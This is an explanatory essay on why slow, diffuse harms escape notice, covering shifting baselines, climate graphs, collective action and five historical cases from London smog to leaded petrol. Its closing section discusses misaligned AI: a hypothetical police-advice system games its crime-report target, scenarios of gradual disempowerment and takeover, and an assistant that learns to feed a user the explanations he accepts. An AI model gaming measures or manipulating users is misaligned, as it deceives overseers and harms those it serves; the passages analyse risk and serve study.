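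The baseline can also shift much faster, within one person's life. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to pick out weather tweets, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

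Moore and colleagues compared recent temperatures in each county and week of the year with the average for 1981 to 1990. Some counties and some weeks of the year had warmed more than others since then, so they could compare people who had already had several unusual years with people for whom the same temperature was new.

People tweeted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the same temperatures recurred year after year. In cold weather, a week 3°C below the old average drew no extra tweets once a county had experienced such weeks for more than five years in a row. The effect faded even faster in hot, humid weather, though this estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people judge the temperature against the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years.

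People seem to have stopped remarking on the weather while it was still making them feel worse. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had instead adapted, perhaps by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, so that the weather no longer bothered them. The researchers measured how positive or negative the language was in tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the language more negative, and still did after five to ten years.

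### Why a steady rise feels small

Suppose the average temperature rises by 0.05°C every year, and people compare each year with the average of the previous five. Those five years are, on average, three years old, so:

felt anomaly = yearly rise × average age of the baseline = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15°C

| Years since the rise began | Total rise | Baseline | Felt anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50°C | 0.35°C | 0.15°C |
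| 20 | 1.00°C | 0.85°C | 0.15°C |
| 40 | 2.00°C | 1.85°C | 0.15°C |

The felt anomaly depends on how fast the temperature is rising, not on how far it has risen. If people compared today's temperature with the average from two to eight years ago, weighting each year equally, their baseline would be five years old on average and the felt anomaly would still be small, at 0.25°C.

If yearly deaths from the contaminant rise by 2 percent a year, they will always be about 6 percent above the average of the previous five years, even after they have doubled. If they stay level, nothing will seem unusual, however many people die.

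If the temperature instead jumps by 2°C in one year and stays there, the felt anomaly is 2°C in the first year, then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and then zero, which adds up to 6. The gradual rise produces a felt anomaly of 0.15°C a year for 40 years, which also adds up to 6. If people complained in proportion to the felt anomaly, they would complain as much in total about the gradual rise as about the jump, but over a much longer time.

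If people ignore small anomalies, the gradual rise gets less attention than the jump. For example, if nobody remarks on anomalies below 0.5°C, people will talk about the jump for four years and never mention the gradual rise. Complaints may also have less effect when they are spread over decades, because each one is less likely to prompt others.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the temperatures people expect to 40 high-emissions climate simulations of the 21st century. In these simulations, the continental United States became far hotter, but on average 26 percent of years were still cooler than people would have expected, compared with about half if there were no warming. Someone who carefully counted warm and cool years would eventually notice the difference, but few people keep such a count.

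There are reasons to be cautious about the projection. Moore and colleagues predicted how people will react to a century of warming using the estimate of two to eight years, which comes from cold weeks. They argue that this is conservative because comment on hot weeks faded faster. The tweets they studied also cover less than three years, and they inferred the effect of time from differences between places and seasons.

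Tweets also measure attention rather than knowledge. A man who has lived through ten hot summers may know that summers used to be cooler but see no point in saying so again. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was linked to how unusual recent local temperatures were, even after they allowed for the total warming since the 1980s, but they call this an initial result. They also expect storms, floods and wildfires to become normal to people more slowly than average temperatures do, if at all.

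### Showing the whole trend at once

A graph lets people compare old conditions with new ones, but how much it alarms them may depend on what it plots. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) compared graphs of temperature with graphs showing only whether a lake froze each winter.

Grace Liu began the work as a student at Princeton University. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, describes how she learned that the town's Lake Carnegie had not frozen over for several years in a row. Newspaper archives showed that skating there had declined greatly over the past century, and long-term residents told her they missed it.

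In the main experiment, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing whether the lake froze each winter. Liu and colleagues generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong. Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10.

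SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports average ratings of 7.5 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph. With records from real lakes, they were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph showed no temperatures.

Across 799 participants, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperature graph about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the choice of graph had no effect.

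Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works partly by creating an illusion of sudden change. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below some threshold. Winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 2°C, and over 80 years that long-term average rises by 0.05°C a year, from 2°C below the threshold to 2°C above it. The chance that the lake freezes falls from 84 percent to 16 percent, but never by more than about 10 percentage points in a decade. The graph would still show mostly frozen winters at first and mostly unfrozen ones later, and readers could easily imagine a sudden change between the two.

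In another experiment with about 400 people, Liu and colleagues asked whether the pattern clearly changed at some point. According to SciComm Bites, 73 percent of those who saw the lake graph said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more about which year the change happened. With either graph, people who saw a clear change rated the impact of climate change higher.

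This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, since people who already think the change is serious may be quicker to see a turning point. The two graphs also differ in subject. Participants had just read that the town loved skating, and the lake graph showed directly when the lake didn't freeze and skating was impossible, whereas they had to infer this from the temperature graph. *Informing the Boiling Frog* accepts that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could both play a part.

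It is also unclear which group judged better. There is no correct rating from 1 to 10 for a town that has lost its ice, so the experiment can't show that people who saw the temperature graph were too complacent. They gave it 6.6, so they were not indifferent. If the illusion does explain the difference, the lake graph alarms people more partly because they see a sudden change that never happened.

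Officials could similarly graph the contaminant by marking each year in which a town's water exceeded the legal limit. That would probably make a slow trend look more serious, but if the limit were very high, the graph could show decades of safe years while the water steadily got worse. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether people who find a trend more serious will do anything about it.

### When other people's conduct gets worse

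Some slow harms come from organisations that behave slightly worse each year. Writers on this subject usually cite an experiment that is no longer credible. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported that people accept dishonesty more readily if it grows gradually.

In one experiment, researchers showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in it. The jar always held about $10. Participants could approve an estimate by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved them 52 percent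 of the time, compared with 24 percent for the group that had seen a jump.

Participants had some reason to approve false estimates. They earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate, while the 10 percent chance of a check and a $5 fine cost them 50 cents on average. But Gino and Bazerman reported the same pattern when they paid people only for correct judgments, with approval rates of 19 percent after a gradual rise and 3 percent after a jump.

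In February 2025 Bazerman disowned the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino explain where their data came from. He had helped try to repeat one of the studies, but that attempt did not confirm the original result, and he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

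The Harvard Crimson reports that a Harvard Business School investigation found that Gino had committed academic misconduct. The accusations concerned other papers. Harvard later revoked her tenure. Gino denies the allegations and was still fighting the university in court in August 2026, according to *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026).

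Research on people's own dishonesty also gives little support to the idea that people fail to notice when conditions worsen slowly. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs describes four experiments that contradict the belief that people slide into corruption by small steps. But taking a bribe isn't the same as tolerating someone else's, so whether observers notice gradual decline remains an open question.

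People could also notice every step and still do nothing. Suppose a bank raises its yearly charge by $10 each year, and a customer would need to spend $30 worth of time to get an increase reversed. Complaining about the latest $10 may not seem worth the trouble. After ten years she is paying an extra $100 a year, and it would be well worth $30 to undo all ten increases. But if the bank will discuss only the latest one, she still has little reason to complain. She already understands what is happening, so a clearer graph of the charges wouldn't help her.

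### When a problem becomes rarer

Standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when the experimenters warned them about it and told them to resist.

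Similar changes occurred with less trivial judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people began to reject harmless ones. Levari and colleagues suggested that people may fail to notice progress on a social problem because they start counting milder cases as part of it. This might help explain why most Americans tell Gallup that crime is rising even when it has fallen for years, though the experiments didn't test that.

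These results count against the idea that people simply become more and more tolerant, but they are compatible with shifting baselines, because in both cases people seem to judge what they see by what they have seen recently. Milder problems stand out when the worst ones disappear, and may stop seeming worth mentioning when the worst ones become common.

If people judged everything this way, public concern about a problem would stay fairly level whether it grew or shrank. We could then learn little about whether conditions had changed from a survey that found the same level of worry for 20 years. Steady worry would not prove that people were overreacting to a shrinking problem, or that a growing one was under control.

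### From minutes to years

Laboratory experiments compress long changes into a short time. In one of Gino and Bazerman's later studies, people spent about six or seven seconds on each decision, so 16 rounds would take less than two minutes. In the gradual version, the estimates rose by 40 percent over ten rounds. A harm that grew by 2 percent a year would take 17 years to grow that much.

Even a reliable experiment of this kind could overstate or understate how far standards drift. It may understate the drift because someone who saw an accurate estimate a minute ago can probably still remember it, while few people remember what their tap water tasted like 17 years ago. Over a period that long, many people also move away or die, and those who replace them never knew the earlier conditions.

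But people in a laboratory usually judge alone and quickly, with nothing to consult. Over 17 years they can talk to their neighbours, look at old photographs, or read a report by someone who has measured the change. A single comparison by a campaigner can reach many people. Experiments that leave out these sources of information may make people seem worse at noticing slow change than they are.

Experiments like Levari's can show that people's standards shift with what they have recently seen, but they can't measure how many years this takes outside the laboratory. The tweets are better evidence of how long it takes, but only for weather. There is no good reason to expect people to get used to polluted water or worsening public services over the same two to eight years.

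Some memories last much longer. The Princeton residents who talked to Liu still missed skating on Lake Carnegie, perhaps because people either can or can't skate in a given winter, which is easier to remember than an average temperature. But Liu had sought out longtime residents. Someone who moved to Princeton after the lake stopped freezing would have to learn about the skating from them or from the newspaper archives.

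## When have slow, widespread harms drawn a response, and did it take alarm?

Coal smoke, cigarettes, thinning ozone and lead in petrol all harmed people gradually, and governments eventually acted on each. A worried public pushed governments to act in some cases, while in others officials acted on figures that few people had seen.

### What sudden events do

Political scientists have mostly studied what follows sudden disasters. John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). He thought officials seldom take up a problem because of statistics alone and usually need a push, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a personal experience. The push gives people who already favour a measure a short time to get it adopted. That time may pass without change if nobody has a workable proposal ready or the politics are unfavourable.

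Most researchers now define a potential focusing event as Birkland did in *After Disaster*, a 1997 book that compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The ferry accident easily meets this definition, while the contaminant hardly meets it at all.

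Even disasters that fit the definition often change little. Earthquakes led Congress to do more work on preventing future damage than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it, while hurricanes had few such advocates. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But after Three Mile Island, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised and interpreted the accident differently. DeLeo and colleagues describe something similar after American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy.

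Slow harms usually come to attention only through what Kingdon called indicators, the statistics that track a problem. DeLeo and colleagues argue that a count can draw attention as a disaster does if it rises fast enough. They examined how often the Congressional Record mentioned new diseases between 1995 and 2020. They report that about eight more human cases of bird flu in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more entries, while about 1.7 million more cases of Covid-19 were associated with a rise of about 70 percent. Congress was worried that bird flu might become a pandemic, which helps explain the difference, but its attention didn't follow the number of people who were ill.

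Slowness can also help a response. Bird flu cases built up over several years, which gave officials time to rethink how they would manage an emergency and who would be liable for a faulty vaccine.

### Why large groups stay quiet

People may do nothing about a shared loss even when all of them know about it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that we should expect this from rational, self-interested people in a large group, because each person's effort makes almost no difference to the result and each will enjoy it whether or not they helped.

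Suppose ten factories release the contaminant, and stopping would cost each of them $20 million. Clean water is worth $58 to each of the 10 million people who drink it, so they would gain $580 million and the factories would lose $200 million. Now suppose that a resident who spends a day lobbying raises the chance of a ban by 1 in 100,000, while a factory that hires a lobbyist lowers it by 5 percentage points:

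resident's expected gain = $58 × 1/100,000 = $0.0006

factory's expected gain = $20,000,000 × 0.05 = $1,000,000

A factory will pay for a lobbyist, but a resident would be giving up a day for less than a tenth of a cent. Officials may therefore hear from all ten factories and almost none of the residents, although the residents together have nearly three times as much at stake.

Olson thought that large groups organise only if someone compels their members to contribute, as some trade unions do, or offers them a separate benefit for joining. Otherwise they become "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence, such as consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers. People may still do things that take almost no effort or money, such as voting. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the eighteenth-century English would have voted to bring back their exiled royal family but would not have given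 twenty shillings to do it.

Olson's explanation differs from the psychological ones. A resident who worries about the water every day may stay at home just like one who never thinks about it, and only a survey would tell them apart. If he is right, making people more worried may not make them much more active.

Olson's theory is incomplete, because large environmental movements exist. He considered it less useful for philanthropic and religious groups, whose members have aims besides their own gain. A few people can also act on behalf of a large population. Winning a ban takes about the same work whether it protects a thousand people or 10 million, and a population of 10 million is more likely to include a few doctors, scientists or politicians who will do that work.

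### Five slow harms

| Harm | Early evidence | What made it visible | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| London coal smoke | Parliament passed a smoke law in 1853 | A count of deaths after the smog of 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 |
| Smoking | Large studies of lung cancer patients, 1950 | A series of official reports | US warning labels in 1966, end of US broadcast advertising in 1971 |
| Ozone depletion | Chemists' prediction, 1974 | The Antarctic "hole", 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
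| Fine particles | A study of six American cities, 1993 | Occasional severe smogs | US limit in 1997, uneven action elsewhere |
| Lead in US petrol | Deaths of refinery workers, 1924 | Blood tests, 1976 to 1980 | Cut of about 90 percent, 1985 to 1986 |

How long a response took depends heavily on when one starts counting. Britain passed the Clean Air Act less than four years after London's 1952 smog, but more than a century after its first attempt to control the city's smoke.

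### The London smog

On Friday 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke from London's coal fires, and the resulting smog lasted until Tuesday. Londoners were used to fog. Farran's *The Great London Smog of 1952* reports that newspapers wrote about halted transport, burglaries and cancelled sport. The first estimate of the effect on health came several weeks later.

It came from the government's chief medical statistician. Logan (1953), in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, used the number of deaths that Greater London registered each week. There were 2,062 in the week that ended as the smog began, then 4,703, then 3,138. If the first figure was normal, the extra deaths over the next two weeks were:

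4,703 + 3,138 − 2 × 2,062 = 3,717

Logan compared those two weeks with the same weeks in the previous five years and found 4,075 more deaths, so he settled on an estimate of about 4,000. For a few days, Londoners had died at a rate rarely seen in the city since the cholera epidemic of 1854.

People could miss this partly because the deaths were spread across a large population. Four thousand deaths among 8.5 million people is about 1 in 2,100, so only about one Londoner in eleven would have lost someone from a circle of 200 acquaintances. Many of the dead were elderly, and the recorded cause was often bronchitis or heart disease, which killed Londoners every winter. Doctors and undertakers might have noticed that they were busier, but only someone with the totals for the whole city could see how many had died.

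The toll was probably higher than Logan's figure. Deaths stayed well above normal until March. The government blamed influenza, but that winter's epidemic was mild. Farran cites the historian David Kynaston's estimate of closer to 12,000 deaths.

Once the figures were out, critics used them against the government. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the MP Norman Dodds told Parliament that 6,000 more people had died in Greater London that December than in the previous December, and compared this with a smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, that killed 20. Ministers were reluctant to do much. Harold Macmillan, then responsible for housing, suggested a committee in a private memorandum and observed that "we can seem to be very busy". Pressure from the press, the public, doctors and MPs led the government to appoint a committee under the industrialist Hugh Beaver, and its reports formed the basis of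 the Clean Air Act.

There was alarm, but it followed the count of deaths rather than the smog itself. The smog still mattered because it concentrated deaths in one place and time, causing the sudden rise that Logan measured.

The Beaver committee's economic case left out the deaths. The committee estimated that air pollution did £250 million of damage a year, mostly to property, and that smoky fires wasted another £25 million to £50 million of heat. It also found that household fires were the main source of smoke, so the public had no villain to blame. Under the Clean Air Act 1956, households in smoke control areas could claim grants for most of the cost of switching to cleaner fuel. The Act gave factories up to seven years to alter old equipment and didn't cover sulphur or diesel fumes. By late 1959, 104 smoke control orders were in force in England and Wales.

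### Smoking

The evidence on smoking was strong long before governments did much about it. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, and 27 of the others were, so the odds of lung cancer were about 14 times as high for smokers.

At the time of the smog, Britain's health minister, Iain Macleod, complained that "anyone would think fog had only started in London since I became Minister". In 1954 he told Parliament that the link between smoking and lung cancer was real, and then smoked through the press conference. That year, American cigarette companies ran a joint advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, casting doubt on the evidence and promising more research. The companies were a small group with a great deal to lose, as in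 Olson's theory, while smokers were a huge group, and many of them enjoyed smoking and couldn't easily stop.

Lung cancer takes decades to appear, so smoking produced no single disaster to alarm the public, and even a smoker who developed the disease couldn't point to the day the harm was done. Official reports had to draw the attention that a disaster would have drawn. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, released a review of the evidence on a Saturday in January 1964, partly to get heavy coverage in the Sunday newspapers. American cigarette consumption per adult had peaked the year before. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 percent did by the early 2020s.

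That is a very large change, but it took more than half a century, and millions of people died of smoking in the meantime. It came through many separate measures, including taxes, lawsuits and bans on smoking indoors. The bans became easier to defend once researchers showed that smoke harmed people who had never chosen to smoke. Public concern probably helped to sustain this effort, but no single moment of alarm explains it.

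### The ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they reach the upper atmosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

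The predicted victims of CFCs were an unknown share of the people who would get skin cancer decades later. Even so, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays within a few years, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. This is evidence that the public can react to a prediction about statistical victims, but giving up spray cans was easy, and each person could do it alone.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 percent since the 1960s. Satellite maps soon showed the thinned region as a dark patch over the continent, and people called it a hole. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

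The image of the ozone hole may have influenced the Montreal Protocol less than the order of events suggests. Governments had already agreed a general treaty on ozone two months before the British report, and the scientists who flew through the hole to find its cause announced their main results just after the protocol was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks. Industry's position also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it had some prospect of selling substitutes. The hole probably had more effect after the signing, as governments tightened the protocol in 1990 and 1992 until it required a complete phase-out.

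### Fine particles

Fine particles are specks of soot, dust and chemicals less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They come from engines, power stations, farms and household fires. According to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025), outdoor fine particles caused 4.9 million of the 7.9 million deaths from air pollution in 2023. At that rate, they cause as many deaths about every seven hours as Logan counted in the London smog.

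The risk to each person is also comparable. Worldwide, 4.9 million deaths a year is an average risk of about 1 in 1,650, a little higher than each Londoner's risk from the smog. But the smog deaths occurred within about two weeks, while deaths from particles are spread throughout the year and result mostly from diseases that have other causes too.

The trend is no more striking than the total. The Health Effects Institute (2025) reports that air pollution caused 5.99 million deaths from long-lasting diseases such as heart disease and cancer in 2000 and 6.8 million in 2023, a rise of about 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, each year's total would be less than 2 percent above the average of the previous five years. The world's population grew faster than the number of deaths, so the average risk per person fell.

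People become alarmed when the air is visibly bad. Beijing had extreme smog in January 2013, the Chinese government announced a national air pollution plan that September, and particle levels in the country fell by roughly 40 percent over the next decade. China still had more than 2 million deaths from air pollution in 2023, as did India. Reporters have very little to write about when air has become cleaner but continues to kill people.

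A named victim has not made much difference either. Farran describes how a London coroner found that air pollution had caused a child's death, which gave campaigners an identified victim of a harm that usually has none. She thinks politicians have still failed to deal with the problem firmly.

### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to American petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. The public became alarmed in October 1924, when five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after lead poisoning made them delirious. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and several places banned the sale of leaded petrol. A government committee then found no good reason to prohibit it, and sales resumed. The deaths had drawn attention to the danger for workers who handled concentrated lead, but nobody could yet show what small amounts from exhaust pipes did to everyone else.

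A national health survey tested the blood of thousands of Americans from 1976 to 1980 and found that the average lead level fell by 37 percent over that time. The amount of lead that refiners put into petrol roughly halved over the same period, mainly because new cars needed unleaded fuel. Lead in blood and lead in petrol also rose and fell together from season to season. This was strong evidence that much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol, and that removing it from petrol would quickly lower blood lead levels.

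The Environmental Protection Agency then had to decide whether a further cut was worth its cost. For this it needed to put deaths and money on the same scale, using the value of a statistical life. For the contaminant, that value was $5.8 million, based on what people would pay to be rid of the risk. Economists often estimate it from wages instead, by looking at how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose it would cost $200 million to remove the contaminant that kills 100 people:

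net benefit = 100 × $5.8 million − $200 million = $380 million

The removal would be worthwhile at any value above $2 million per life, so the exact figure doesn't matter here. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone is frightened, and it also corrects for the imbalance Olson described. No resident would spend a day lobbying over $58, but an official who multiplies it by 10 million can compare the total with the factories' losses.

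In its 1985 analysis, the agency estimated that cutting the lead in petrol would cost refineries about $600 million in 1986. It estimated the benefits at about $1.9 billion, or nearly $8 billion if lower blood pressure in adults was included. Most of the blood pressure benefit came from deaths avoided, which the agency valued at about $1 million each. The agency didn't rely on the blood pressure evidence because it was new, and didn't need to, since savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the refineries' costs. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

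This is the best of the five cases for action without alarm, because no disaster preceded the rule and the decisive evidence was a series of blood tests and a table of costs. However, when the Reagan administration considered loosening the existing limits in 1982, paediatricians, environmental groups and newspaper columnists objected, and their opposition helped keep the issue open until the analysis was ready. A few dozen people who understood the evidence may have mattered more than general public concern.

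The method is limited because an agency can count only harms that someone has measured, and can impose a rule only if the law allows it. Without authority over petrol, a regulator with the same figures would have had to persuade Congress, where public alarm might have been much more useful.

### What the cases have in common

Reliable measurement played a part in every case. Death registrations, hospital records, ozone readings and blood tests turned a vague suspicion into figures that opponents found hard to dismiss. The remedies that governments adopted fastest were also fairly cheap. Refiners could make petrol without lead, and chemical companies could sell other gases. Particle pollution is harder to reduce because it has many sources, and each needs a different and sometimes expensive fix.

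A concrete image or identifiable group of victims seems to help draw a response, but is not essential. The ozone hole had a memorable image, but the lead rule had nothing similar. Fine particles occasionally turn the air brown, and attention tends to fade when the sky clears.

A known culprit can help or hinder a response. It gives people someone to blame and a regulator someone to instruct. But a handful of large companies can organise far more easily than the people they harm. The cigarette companies organised resistance for decades, whereas DuPont stopped resisting when it saw a way to profit from the change. Millions of people caused London's smoke, and Parliament dealt with them by offering grants.

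Five cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a harm with a clear culprit is easier to measure, and companies are less determined to dispute the measurements when the remedy is cheap.

There is also a selection problem, because people can only compare harms that somebody noticed. Imagine 100 slow harms, of which researchers measure 40 and governments act on 20 of those. A historian who studied the measured harms would conclude that governments act half the time, when the true figure is one in five. The historian would also find a reliable measure in every case, because the study would leave out harms without one.

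Such comparisons can miss deaths from everyday pollution. After the 1952 smog, Logan searched old records for sudden jumps in deaths and found four earlier fogs that had killed Londoners. But Thorsheim, in *The truth about London's killer fog*, writes that everyday air pollution killed thousands more people each year than crises like the smog did, and that people at the time largely overlooked this.

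Logan's method could not have found those deaths. If smoke had killed 80 Londoners every week, it would have killed 4,160 in a year, slightly more than his estimate for the smog. The same 80 weekly deaths would have been in the figures for each of the previous five years, so he would have subtracted them as part of the normal number of deaths.

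## Which harms from misaligned AI would be slow and spread out?

Some researchers think misaligned AI could do much of its damage the way everyday coal smoke killed Londoners, over years and without standing out in any week's figures. The better-known fear is of a sudden takeover, more like the ferry accident, in which a powerful system escapes its developers' control and quickly overpowers everyone else. The accounts of slow damage to society as a whole are arguments about the future, with little data behind them, but researchers have measured some smaller harms among people who already use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

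### When the figures improve and the world doesn't

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade a man to vote for its candidate, but not whether voting that way would help create the society he wants. AI systems learn by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that score well, so Christiano expects them to make us much better at reaching easily measured goals.

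People will therefore use measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for value to customers, or reported crime for crime. Christiano thinks the stand-ins will gradually come apart from the real thing. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. The city trains an AI system to advise its police and scores it on how far reports fall. The system finds that a slow, discouraging complaints process lowers reports more cheaply than preventing crimes does:

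reported crimes = crimes × share reported

before: 10,000 × 0.50 = 5,000

after: 11,000 × 0.40 = 4,400

Crime reports have fallen by 12 percent while crime has risen by 10 percent. The official figure has therefore improved, but the system is misaligned because the city wanted less crime.

This would remove reliable measurement, which helped with every slow harm that governments eventually dealt with. Logan could count the smog's victims from death registrations because nobody had trained the registrars to keep the number down.

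Christiano expects people to fix such failures for a while by choosing better measures, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to understand. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer. Well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether things were going well, and most people might never agree that they weren't. His essay offers no data for this. The problem is familiar from human institutions, which also chase targets, but his claim that AI will make it too large to correct is a prediction.

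### Noticing without being able to stop it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper suggests that these institutions' need for people to run them may matter even more. A state needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and police who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive.

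Rising incomes could hide a fall in workers' share of the economy. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. Suppose the economy doubles from 100 units to 200 while their share falls to 40 percent. Their total pay rises from 60 units to 80, so they are a third richer even though their share has fallen by a third. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They fear that it could become absolute, with people unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

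Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to stop these harms even if they noticed them, because they would have to resist through institutions that were under the same pressure. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. If voters asked the government to protect their jobs, companies that profited from AI could spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. The government might instead tax AI and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Christiano sees a similar obstacle between countries, since any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

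The bank customer who understands every increase in her charges but can dispute only the latest one is in a similar position. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, showing people the trend more clearly would help them less than it does in the case of a lake that no longer freezes.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to be misaligned. Each one could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole served people less and less. It would also be hard to tell how far the process had gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture humans still create.

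Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons. They assume that AI will eventually do nearly all human work better or more cheaply. The oil states are only a partial analogy, since people there still staff the government and the army. The figure of 60 percent shows how much workers have to lose, but it had been remarkably stable when the paper was written, so it isn't evidence that their losses had begun.

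### How long the slow part would last

"Slow" harms from AI may unfold much faster than those from coal smoke did. In the comments under his essay, Christiano conceded that the gradual part of his story was misleading in one respect, because it could look "pretty brief" to an onlooker. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology, and thought a takeover by robots might come perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He also thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, replied that the in-between state was unstable, because people whose AI was fairly well aligned would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose nearly everything.

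A harm that ran its course in a year would be over before people's sense of normal could adjust to it, at least if they adjust as slowly as they do to changes in the weather. It might also be over before anyone could collect statistics on it or pass a law to address it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slow build-up with a sudden end. In accumulative AI risk, as Kasirzadeh defines it, many smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Most writing on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, imagines a single decisive event instead.

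Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. Everyone would notice the blackout, but it does so much damage only because of the harms that had built up over the preceding years.

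One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one region spreads, as Covid-19 did. But the pandemic also showed that the world can get through a global crisis. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would recognise that society was close to collapse. Without a way to recognise this, it is hard to distinguish a dangerous build-up from serious but survivable problems.

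### Harms that no single answer reveals

Some possible harms are small enough to study in one person's use of an assistant. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supplying them, and the user finds it harder to consider others.

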